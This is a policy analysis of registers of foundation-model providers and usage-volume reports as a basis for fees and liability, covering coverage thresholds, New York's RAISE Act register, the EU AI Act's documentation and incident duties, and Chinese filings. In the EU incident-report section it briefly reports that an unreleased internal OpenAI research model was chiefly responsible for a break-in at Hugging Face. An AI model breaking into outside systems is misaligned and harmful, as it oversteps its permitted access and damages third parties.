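# Registering foundation-model providers and reporting their usage volumes as a basis for fees and liability

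## What a provider register with volume reports is, and what it is meant to do

A provider register is an official list of the companies that supply foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of other apps. With volume reports, each company on the list (a registrant) also files a periodic return stating how much its models ran, in which fields people used them, and how accurate they are in those fields. A government might want the list just to know who supplies these models. It might also want to base fees on the returns, or let courts use them when someone must pay for harm a model has caused. Parts of this scheme exist in law today, but no government yet collects all of this information.

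### How a request reaches a provider

A foundation model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula, that its developer trained on broad data so that others could adapt it to many tasks. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that models in OpenAI's early GPT-3 family had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. To train a model, the developer splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, runs them through the network, and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts each next token well. GPT-3's training text came to 499 billion tokens.

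The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available, directly or through others. A volume report measures inference, which is running the trained model on a new input to get an output. Proposals to regulate the most advanced models mostly measure training instead, in arithmetic operations.

Suppose someone opens a supermarket's recipe app and asks what to use instead of buttermilk. The supermarket doesn't have its own model, so its app adds some standing instructions (keep to cooking, suggest products we stock) and sends the whole text to a provider. The provider's computers split the text into, say, 400 tokens, run the model, and send back an answer of 150 tokens, which the app displays. At the end of the month, the provider bills the supermarket for the tokens. The cook may never learn the provider's name. The provider has a record of one request and 550 tokens on the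 supermarket's account, but doesn't know whether the suggested substitute worked.

That exchange shows much of what makes volume reports hard. It can be counted as one request, 550 tokens or one user. It can be classified as retail, by customer, or as food, by topic. Another company, such as a cloud service that resells the model, could have stood between the provider and the supermarket. Or the supermarket could have downloaded a model whose parameters the provider had published and run it on its own machines, leaving the provider with no record of the exchange.

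### What the register would hold, and who needs it

The register would hold four kinds of information. Identity covers the company's legal name, address, contact and the models it offers. Inference volume is how much those models ran in the reporting period, in tokens, requests, users or another stated unit. Domain is the field of use, such as health, law or programming. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), ideally with a separate benchmark for each domain.

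Few uses need all four.

| Use of the register | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Knowing who is active | Identity, kept up to date |
| Fee that recovers the regulator's costs | Identity and one rough measure of size |
| Charge equal to the harm done | Volume by domain, error rates, and the cost of an error |
| Liability, provider known | Identity, and which model ran when |
| Liability, provider unknown | Each provider's volume in the relevant domain and period |

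A cost-recovery fee can rest on a much rougher measure than a corrective charge can. The regulator already knows the budget it has to recover and only needs to divide it among firms, so if the measure is somewhat wrong, one firm pays a little of another's bill. A corrective charge, which economists call Pigouvian, has to match the damage that an activity does to other people. Suppose two providers each handle a billion requests a year, one mostly for recipe apps and the other mostly for hospital staff checking drug doses. A regulator recovering its costs could reasonably charge them the same, but a regulator pricing harm could not. Even a good accuracy score would only partly help set the corrective charge, because it measures how often a model gives wrong answers on a test, not how many wrong answers people acted on or what happened next.

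For liability, the register is useful mainly because it identifies providers. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that people can sue a business because it has registered a name and an address at which they can serve legal papers. Volume matters only where a claimant cannot show whose model caused the harm and a court considers dividing the damages by market share.

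This is more complicated for AI agents, which take a general instruction and carry it out over many steps by themselves, for instance by sending emails or signing contracts. A legislature could make either the user who sent out the agent or the developer of the underlying model strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). Hadfield argues that neither rule works unless the injured party can find out whom to sue, and therefore wants a separate register of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by Werbach, modelled on corporate law, with a basic tier that gives each agent a unique identifier and a standard tier that records its function and the party responsible for deploying it. A provider register could not do this, because it would show which companies supply models but not which model a particular agent was running.

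### Where the idea comes from

The published proposals for AI registers started from how little governments knew about AI models, not from fees. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about the new models, and that each company could only guess at what its rivals were building. At the time, Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also advising OpenAI, and Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, headed the Carnegie Endowment. O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

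One proposed national registry would cover models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. The minimum penalty for a deceptive or inadequate filing would be removal from the registry. The registry would impose no other duties.

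The three authors added that a registry would separate scrupulous companies from the rest, since a company that dodges such an easy requirement probably deserves a closer look. That argument assumes that filing is cheap and harmless for the company. Once fees rise with reported volume, every firm has a commercial reason to underreport, and evasion is no longer much of a sign of bad intent.

A year later McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield as the fourth author, turned the short essay into a detailed design. Developers would register a model before its public release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Related versions could share an entry as a "family", so that a minor update would need little more than a name. The compulsory fields are:

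- the developer's legal name, trade names, registration number, legal structure, address and contacts, with each model's name, status and release date;
- how open the model is, including who can obtain its parameters, training data and code;
- the number of parameters, the training compute, and the amount and type of training data;
- a high-level description of the architecture, meaning how the network's parts fit together;
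- the total computing capacity of the hardware that trains and runs the model, and the name of any cloud service;
- security measures;
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer carried out;
- a plain-language account of what the model does, and a summary of how the developer monitors it after release.

The list does not include inference volume, and the tokens it does include are tokens of training text. The nearest compulsory field is computing capacity, which limits how much a provider could run but does not show how much it did run, and which combines training with inference. "Annual revenue from a model" and "major model clients" are optional. The omission is a problem for the proposed scheme because it would fine businesses that use unregistered models in proportion to the scale of use, which someone would have to measure.

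The proposal covers accuracy only weakly. Developers would have to share the results of the tests they chose to run, down to individual questions where possible. The proposal requires no particular test, on the ground that the science of evaluation is immature. That is defensible for a registry meant to inform policymakers, but it makes the results nearly useless for comparing registrants, since two companies could report scores from different tests. The coverage of domain is no better. A developer could meet the requirement with a few sentences on a model's main purposes and major alternative uses, without figures for how much use falls in each.

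Both proposals list models, but a register built for fees and lawsuits has to list companies, because only a legal person can pay. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

Hadfield's later work moves some way towards usage. The 2026 paper presents registration as a matter of "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for what a state can see of the society it governs. Early states mapped plots of land, and later imposed surnames, largely so that they could tax land and what it produced. Hadfield says that the United States has no register specific to AI, though New York now has one. The disclosures in the paper are still much like those of 2023. They cover a model's size, data, tests and known risks, but not how much it is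 used.

Under Hadfield's proposal, commercial buyers would have to verify that a model is registered, possibly every time they call it. If they checked at every call and the checks ran through the registry's own computers, its log would count requests without anyone filing a return, though Hadfield does not seem to intend this. The log would also be a sensitive record of who uses which model. It might miss businesses that download a model and run it in-house, since Hadfield leaves open whether they would have to check.

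The clearest step came in August 2026, when Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies, proposed "model deployment cards" that companies would publish regularly, perhaps after each financial quarter. The cards could include use-case statistics and measures of how reliable and honest a model is towards its users. They could also include token usage by model, but Hadfield and colleagues list this among the metrics for models' use inside the AI company, so the cards would still not count sales to customers. Publication would be voluntary at first, with some figures open to everyone and others only to auditors or regulators. The article also outlines an "agent profile" that would name the model behind an agent, which is the link a provider register lacks.

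### The objection: paperwork now, licensing later

Critics make two conflicting complaints about registers. The first is that they do too little. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that registration, like disclosure, licensing and auditing, may fail to address the intended risk, or may burden small developers and researchers while large companies absorb the cost. The brief favors adverse event reports, like those drug regulators collect, and outside audits under government oversight.

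Supporters say the burden is small by design. McKernon and colleagues would collect mostly what developers already know about their models, and exclude anything without a clear purpose. Hadfield adds that a company ought to be keeping such records for its own sake. The two camps also share some ground. Cuéllar is an author of both the 2023 registry proposal and the Stanford brief, and the brief urges governments to learn more about the risks and reliability of AI systems before they regulate. Adverse-event reports also have to be matched to a named model, so McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to an incident database.

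The argument that registrants need only copy out what is already in their files is weaker for volume reports. Providers that bill by the token already count tokens, and Hadfield and colleagues say that developers already have most of the data for their deployment cards. But sorting billions of requests by field, and testing accuracy in each, would be new work for many registrants, so the argument doesn't cover it. That work has to be justified by the fee or liability rule that uses the results.

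The other complaint is that a register is a step towards licensing. The two differ in whether a company needs permission to operate. A licensing scheme, as McKernon and colleagues define it, determines who may engage in an activity. It takes effect before a product reaches the market and includes a way to remove products that fail. Registration in the strict sense only requires a company to submit a complete and truthful filing, and the office cannot refuse a company because it objects to what the filing contains.

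McKernon and colleagues reply that their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they recommend against combining it with licensing or mandatory standards. The reply is sincere but only partly reassuring, because their own list of things a registry could make possible includes licensing systems, and Hadfield and colleagues had already called registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers want licences later. In the 2026 paper, Hadfield goes further, writing that because buyers must check a model's status, suspending a registration could work as an "off-switch" if a serious enough danger were discovered. Even if entry is automatic, a register whose keeper can halt a product on safety grounds is a licensing scheme in the way that matters most to the registered companies.

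Critics of registers can point to two cases. China's 2021 rules required providers of certain algorithms to file their name, their domain of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that this registration process became a licensing regime that now gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and, as Just Security noted, expressly created no mandatory licensing. Within weeks, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, citing the administration's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's model Fable. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of American politics,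 agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The American case is weaker evidence against registers than the Chinese one, because the administration acted without a register. It does suggest that a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing gives companies little protection.

In a register with volume reports, accuracy scores need the most caution, because a single amendment could turn a reported benchmark score into a pass mark. Hadfield mentions a 2024 Chinese draft standard, part of that country's licensing of AI models, that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly" (the quotation marks are Hadfield's). Volume figures carry less of that risk. Fines for late or false returns would be enough to enforce a register that exists to support fees and lawsuits, so the drafter could leave out both the ban on unregistered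 models and the power to suspend.

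## Deciding who must register

Lawmakers and their advisers have mostly proposed four measures for deciding which AI companies a rule should cover: the computing used to train a model, the corporate group's revenue, its research spending, and the number of people who use its products. Most of these rules target companies whose models might cause a catastrophe. A usage register is meant to provide a basis for fees and liability, so a threshold designed for those rules can work poorly for it.

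### Training compute

The usual measure is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while New York and California start at 10^26. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters would cross the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 170 trillion.

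If compute determines who must register, a company could register before its first sale, because a developer can estimate compute before a model has any users. This measure catches the few firms that train the largest models but misses companies that get good results from smaller ones. That gap matters a lot for a usage register, because small models are cheap to run and so attract high-volume work.

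Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly a training-compute threshold can start to miss capable models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a question before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Both models do better when they have longer to reason, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing this takes at inference.

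Even the amount of computing used in training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that generated artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. If a model goes on learning after release, all of its use might count as training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but leaves unclear whether artificial data and failed runs count. A company near the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the reading that exempts it, and a regulator would have to go through its training records to prove otherwise.

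Companies can also avoid registering through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended Act drops this clause. This changes little for the big labs, since training one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. But a company that only distils other companies' models can now serve any number of users without registering.

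### Revenue, spending and users

New York and California add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" must have trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates (companies under common control with it), have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is hard to hide, and a company can't avoid the test by moving its model into a subsidiary. But gross revenue has little to do with AI. A carmaker would pass the revenue test without selling any AI services, while a lab funded by investors would fail it.

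New York's earlier text handled investor-funded labs better. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced this spending test with a revenue test. A lab with no sales that had raised $3 billion from investors and spent half of it on training would have counted as large under the old text but doesn't under the new one. The revenue test is also slow. A company whose sales take off in February 2027 counts as large only from January 2028, by which time a popular chatbot could have had a year of heavy use.

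A spending test can cover a lab with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, sets a lower threshold of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months, or about $333 million a year on average. It also keeps the 10^26 computing threshold and requires revenue above $50 million over the same 36 months, so it would still not cover a lab with no sales. Companies would have to check every month whether they meet the thresholds, which shortens the lag. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they could respond if cheaper computing brought in too many companies, but not if companies learned to build strong models with less computing.

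The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but not on running it for customers. Many companies do both on the same chips, so they would have to divide the cost, and those near the threshold would want to attribute as much as possible to serving customers. A spending test also misses companies that imitate leading models cheaply, which are likely to undercut the leaders and attract heavy use.

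A threshold based on the number of users comes closest to serving the purpose of a volume register. The EU's platform law sets a threshold of 45 million users, and a Utah bill that failed this year, HB 286, would have required child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users. A user threshold covers a popular chatbot however little it cost to make. It works badly for providers that sell to other businesses. The supermarket with the recipe app counts as one customer of its provider, though a million cooks may use the app, and an AI agent working overnight may have no user in the ordinary sense. A company also has to count its users to find out whether it must report them. A token threshold has the same problem, but less severely, because providers that bill by the token already count them.

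| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties | Above 10^25 | None | In force |
| California, large developers | Above 10^26 | Group revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | In force |
| New York, large developers | Above 10^26 | Same as California | In force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, $1 billion of development spending and revenue above $50 million | Pending |
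| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, $10 billion of development spending and revenue above $5 billion | Pending |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample text | None | $1 billion of research and development in a year | Proposal |

New York and California regulate only companies that meet both of their tests, so a company that stays below either threshold is exempt. A usage register would work better if meeting any one test were enough. A provider would register if it passed a compute or spending threshold, or if its models handled more than a set number of tokens a month. That would include the big labs before release, and also the provider of a cheap model that became popular.

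### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case for regulating companies with objections to regulating uses or models. Rules about uses apply very widely. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to things like jobs and loans. Because social media algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement, a small business that posted one might have had to write an assessment. Rules about models face the measurement problems described above and miss dangers outside the models, such as theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by staff.

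Companies change more slowly than their products. The paper compares AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's conduct doesn't usually make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The paper treats a widely used AI system as more like the bank's product because the system needs constant monitoring against new attacks.

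Their most useful point for a register is that any duty triggered by a "new model" needs a definition of one, and developers keep fine-tuning, combining and re-releasing the models they have. A duty on the company avoids this problem because the company must report on all its models, however it divides them up. Usage suits this approach particularly well, because a company's total stays the same when it renames a model or splits it in two. A company may have to register because of a frontier model, but its return should cover every model it runs for customers, including the small, cheap ones that probably handle much of the usage.

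A company might try to avoid registration by spreading its spending over several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements, for instance by applying the common-control tests of banking law, and that the attempt would stand out in a field of five to ten American firms. This seems right for those firms, but they admit to having no very good answer for dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier.

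Spending alone is the wrong way to choose which companies must register, since it would miss companies that spend little but whose models are widely used. This matters sooner for a usage register than for a safety law, because a register must count a model's use even if the model isn't dangerous. Suppose that half of all AI legal advice came from companies that spend far less than $1 billion a year and so didn't have to register. If a court then divided damages by registered market share, every registered company's share would be twice its true size.

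### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a working register of providers in the United States. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Section 1428, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces in full, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give:

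- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning everyone with 5% or more if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, including people who held that much in the past five years, but only owners of 50% or more if it is publicly traded;
- a main contact for government inquiries and two substitutes.

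The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details.

The list of contents ends there, with no field for tokens, requests, users, accuracy or the domains in which people use the models. A company doesn't have to name its models. The closest thing to domain data is in a separate transparency report that a developer publishes with each new frontier model. That report must describe the model's intended uses but doesn't have to include figures.

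The office might be able to add questions on its own, because subdivision 2 says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear how far that power extends. The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Total usage is plausibly relevant to that risk, since a flaw matters more in a widely used model. Asking about a model's accuracy on tax questions would be much harder to justify, and a legislature that wanted that information should probably require it in the statute.

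Renewal every two years is also too infrequent for reporting usage figures. Large developers already have to send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. The National Law Review reports that state guidance requires the summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Developers could report usage volumes on the same schedule.

The fine for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, plus any assessment owed. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in scope. If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, which probably includes the statement, the state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The daily fine provision contains a drafting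 error. It applies to anyone who runs a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act does not define that term, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on November 10, 2026. Companies have until January 1, 2027 to register. The portal is run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register. Both outlets say OpenAI and Anthropic must register, but neither names a company that has done so. The duty to publish the list begins only when section 1428 takes effect.

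### China, California and Illinois

China's filing system is older and selects companies by the kind of service they offer. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilize people. The article sets no threshold for compute, revenue or users, so it can cover small companies as well as large ones. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The country's internet regulator publishes the names of filed services and tells developers of apps built on a filed model to display the model's name and filing number. Section 1428 has no such display rule, which would let a user injured by another company's app identify the underlying model. Another registration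 system could adopt the display rule without the security assessment that makes China's system a form of licensing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1428, so companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, and no public list records their decisions. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law. It imposes similar duties and adds an independent compliance audit, which would be a natural place to check usage figures if a state collected them.

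### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could change all of this by passing a statute that pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws, but it hasn't so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House then tried to curb state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the administration wrote to a Utah Senate leader that HB 286, which had the same thresholds as New York's law, was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Utah Senate.

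Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over Colorado's act, and a court might have tested the administration's position there, but the state replaced the act before any ruling.

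Meanwhile, the bills in Congress have come to restrict state laws less. A House draft in June would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act. Its section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline under which the act would set minimum requirements and leave more protective state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't signed on, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead alone. The bill would still need the signature of a president who wants fewer state rules.

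The July version might not void New York's register, because neither a list of names, addresses and owners nor a report of token volumes clearly falls under any of the three headings, though a court could read "risk transparency" broadly. The assessment pays for administering the Act's duties, so the bigger danger is that the main duties would be voided, leaving little to pay for. A volume return would be safer if it applied to everyone who sells access to a model, whoever trained it, because the bill spares state rules for companies that deploy AI. Under Trahan's floor, it isn't clear who would decide whether a volume return is "more protective" than a federal law that has nothing like it.

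### Four hard cases

The better reading of the Act is that a company does not have to register in New York if it fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little computing of its own. Suppose the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company uses another 10^23 to adapt the model for law firms. The finished model is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing on training, and this company used a two-thousandth of the total. The National Law Review warns, however, that fine-tuning needs a closer look. The same wording seems to exclude a company that buys a finished frontier model and trains nothing. Where a tuned model's usage is recorded depends on who runs it. If the original developer runs it, the tokens appear in that developer's records. If the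 legal-software company runs it on its own machines, they appear in no registrant's records, and only a usage threshold for companies that run models would capture them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a cloud company that only hosts models is not a frontier developer. That exclusion makes sense in a safety law but is awkward in a usage register, because the host may have the only complete count. Suppose a provider sells 70 billion tokens directly and another 30 billion through a cloud company. If only the provider files and it omits the resales, the register shows 70 billion. If the provider reports all 100 billion and the host also reports its 30 billion, the register shows 130 billion. The simplest solution is to make the provider report the full 100 billion and require the host to give it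 the resale figure. The host would file its own return only for models whose developers are not on the register.

The Act's wording covers a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download. The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York, and deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying. A worldwide download page very likely qualifies. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, easily passes the revenue test, so its coverage depends on whether any of its models crossed 10^26. A start-up that gives its models away may fail the revenue test however widely people use them. If a foreign company with no office or assets in New York ignored the law, the state would struggle to collect the penalty of $1,000 a day and could not recall copies that people already have. Since such a developer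 has no record of use to report, here too the practical registrant is the company that runs the model for paying customers.

A lab that keeps its model to itself is the easiest of these cases to decide in New York and the hardest to fit into a volume report. Section 1428 covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it, so a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model only for its own trading would have to register. It would also have to file the quarterly risk summaries, but not a transparency report, because it never deploys the model to anyone else. In China it would be exempt from filing. If the volume report counted only sales to customers, the firm would report zero even though it might run billions of tokens a day. Internal use therefore needs its own line, because adding it to customer volume would make an AI company that uses its own models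 heavily for research look like a bigger supplier than it is and would raise its share of damages for harm to customers it did not serve.

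## What EU AI Act compliance already supplies

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to far more information about foundation models than New York's register will. Providers must document how they built each model, and the developers of the most powerful ones must also report safety tests and serious incidents. But providers don't have to report regularly how much people use their models or what they use them for.

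The duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a foundation model) on the EU market, whatever its revenue and even if it has no office in Europe. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the duties usually start at 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of New York's threshold, so the Act covers many small companies that New York's law leaves out. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, says models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

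In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Omnibus, amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the duties on model providers continue to apply.

### Notification of the largest models

A provider must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider has two weeks to give notice after the model passes the threshold or after it learns that the model will. If a company decides in March on a training run that will pass the threshold in June, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that early notice is feasible because companies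 allocate computing resources well before they start training.

The notification gives the Commission a company name, a model and evidence about the model's training compute. A provider notifies once per model and doesn't have to notify again under this rule when use grows, even from a thousand users to a hundred million.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. That list could help identify the biggest providers for a register, though usually not the providers of cheap, popular models.

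Summaries of training content are a less obvious public source that covers more companies. Every provider must publish one for each model, and the Commission's template begins with the provider's name and contact details and the name of the model. Someone who collected all the summaries would have a rough register of providers, including those that give their models away. However, many companies haven't published one. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through this summary.

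### Technical documentation

The Act's fullest source of data is the technical documentation that a provider must draw up for each model and keep up to date. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, distribution methods, number of parameters, training data, training compute, and known or estimated energy consumption. These items overlap heavily with the fields that McKernon and colleagues proposed for a registry.

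The documentation stays with the provider until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Companies that build products on the model receive a narrower version. A regulator comparing the training compute of 30 providers would have to send 30 requests, unless the models were large enough that their providers had already notified them. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from this documentation if they don't pose systemic risk. Their providers must make "information on model usage" public, but this appears to mean instructions for using the model rather than figures on actual use, since people can run such a model without the provider's knowledge.

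The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, turns Annex XI into a standard form. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Both still have to produce the documentation, but they can choose their own format, which makes comparison harder.

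One field on the form comes close to inference volume. Besides the energy used in training, providers report how many operations the model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on stated hardware. If a provider enters 2 × 10^16 operations for that task, the regulator can work out that each token takes about 2 × 10^11, but not whether the provider generated a billion tokens last month or a trillion. If the regulator also knew how much computing the provider devoted to customers, it could divide that amount by the operations per token to roughly check the reported token count.

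The form is less useful for measuring usage by domain. Providers describe intended uses in words, so a provider could truthfully write "customer service, programming and medical administration" whether medicine made up 1% of its traffic or 60%.

Signatories also promise to keep the documentation, including older versions, for ten years after a model's release. This matters more for liability than for fees, because a person who sues in 2031 over advice a model gave in 2027 may need to know how the provider had built and described the model at that time.

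### Safety tests and incident reports

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code calls for signatories to send the AI Office a safety report for each such model around the time of release and to update it afterwards. The report includes test results and describes how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, but this description doesn't have to include usage volumes.

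The test results don't supply the missing information on accuracy either. Annex XI requires evaluation results but doesn't prescribe a common set of questions, and the safety reports concentrate on dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model's score on designing a pathogen doesn't measure how often it answers tax questions correctly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers tell EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures on compute use and evaluation results.

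Incident reports would be more informative if the AI Office also knew each provider's usage volume. Suppose provider A reports ten serious incidents in a year and provider B reports five. If A handled ten times as many requests, its incident rate was a fifth of B's, although the incident reports alone would make A look twice as dangerous.

The reports also leave out most mistakes. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so bad legal advice that someone noticed in time would not normally count. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps even for dangerous behavior. It isn't clear when a provider has to report unintended behavior that causes no concrete harm, and the duty to report begins only when the provider places a model on the market. OpenAI said that an internal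 research model it never released was chiefly responsible for a separate break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The test of 10,000 business users

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria by which the Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even though its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. Two of these criteria concern how widely the model has spread. One is high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the Act presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure.

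Neither criterion produces a regular count. A provider has to notify the Commission when its training compute passes the threshold, but not when it signs up its 10,000th business customer. The Commission would have to ask for the number or estimate it. Passing 10,000 meets only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

The count is also crude, since the supermarket with the recipe app would again count only once. Even so, the test might be a useful starting point for a register. Providers that sell to businesses already have customer accounts, so they could count them each year with little effort, and the count would at least show which small models had become widely used.

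### The database of high-risk systems

The Act's database of high-risk systems comes closest to sorting AI by domain. Article 49 requires providers to register most systems listed in Annex III before putting them on the market, and requires public bodies to register their use of these systems. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services such as credit. The public will be able to search most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

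An entry in the database lists the company that provides the system, its intended purpose and the countries where it is available. It has no field for the foundation model inside the system or for how often people use the system. For a tool that screens job applications, the database would show who sells it, but not whether it runs on a model from OpenAI or Mistral, or whether employers have used it on a hundred applications or ten million.

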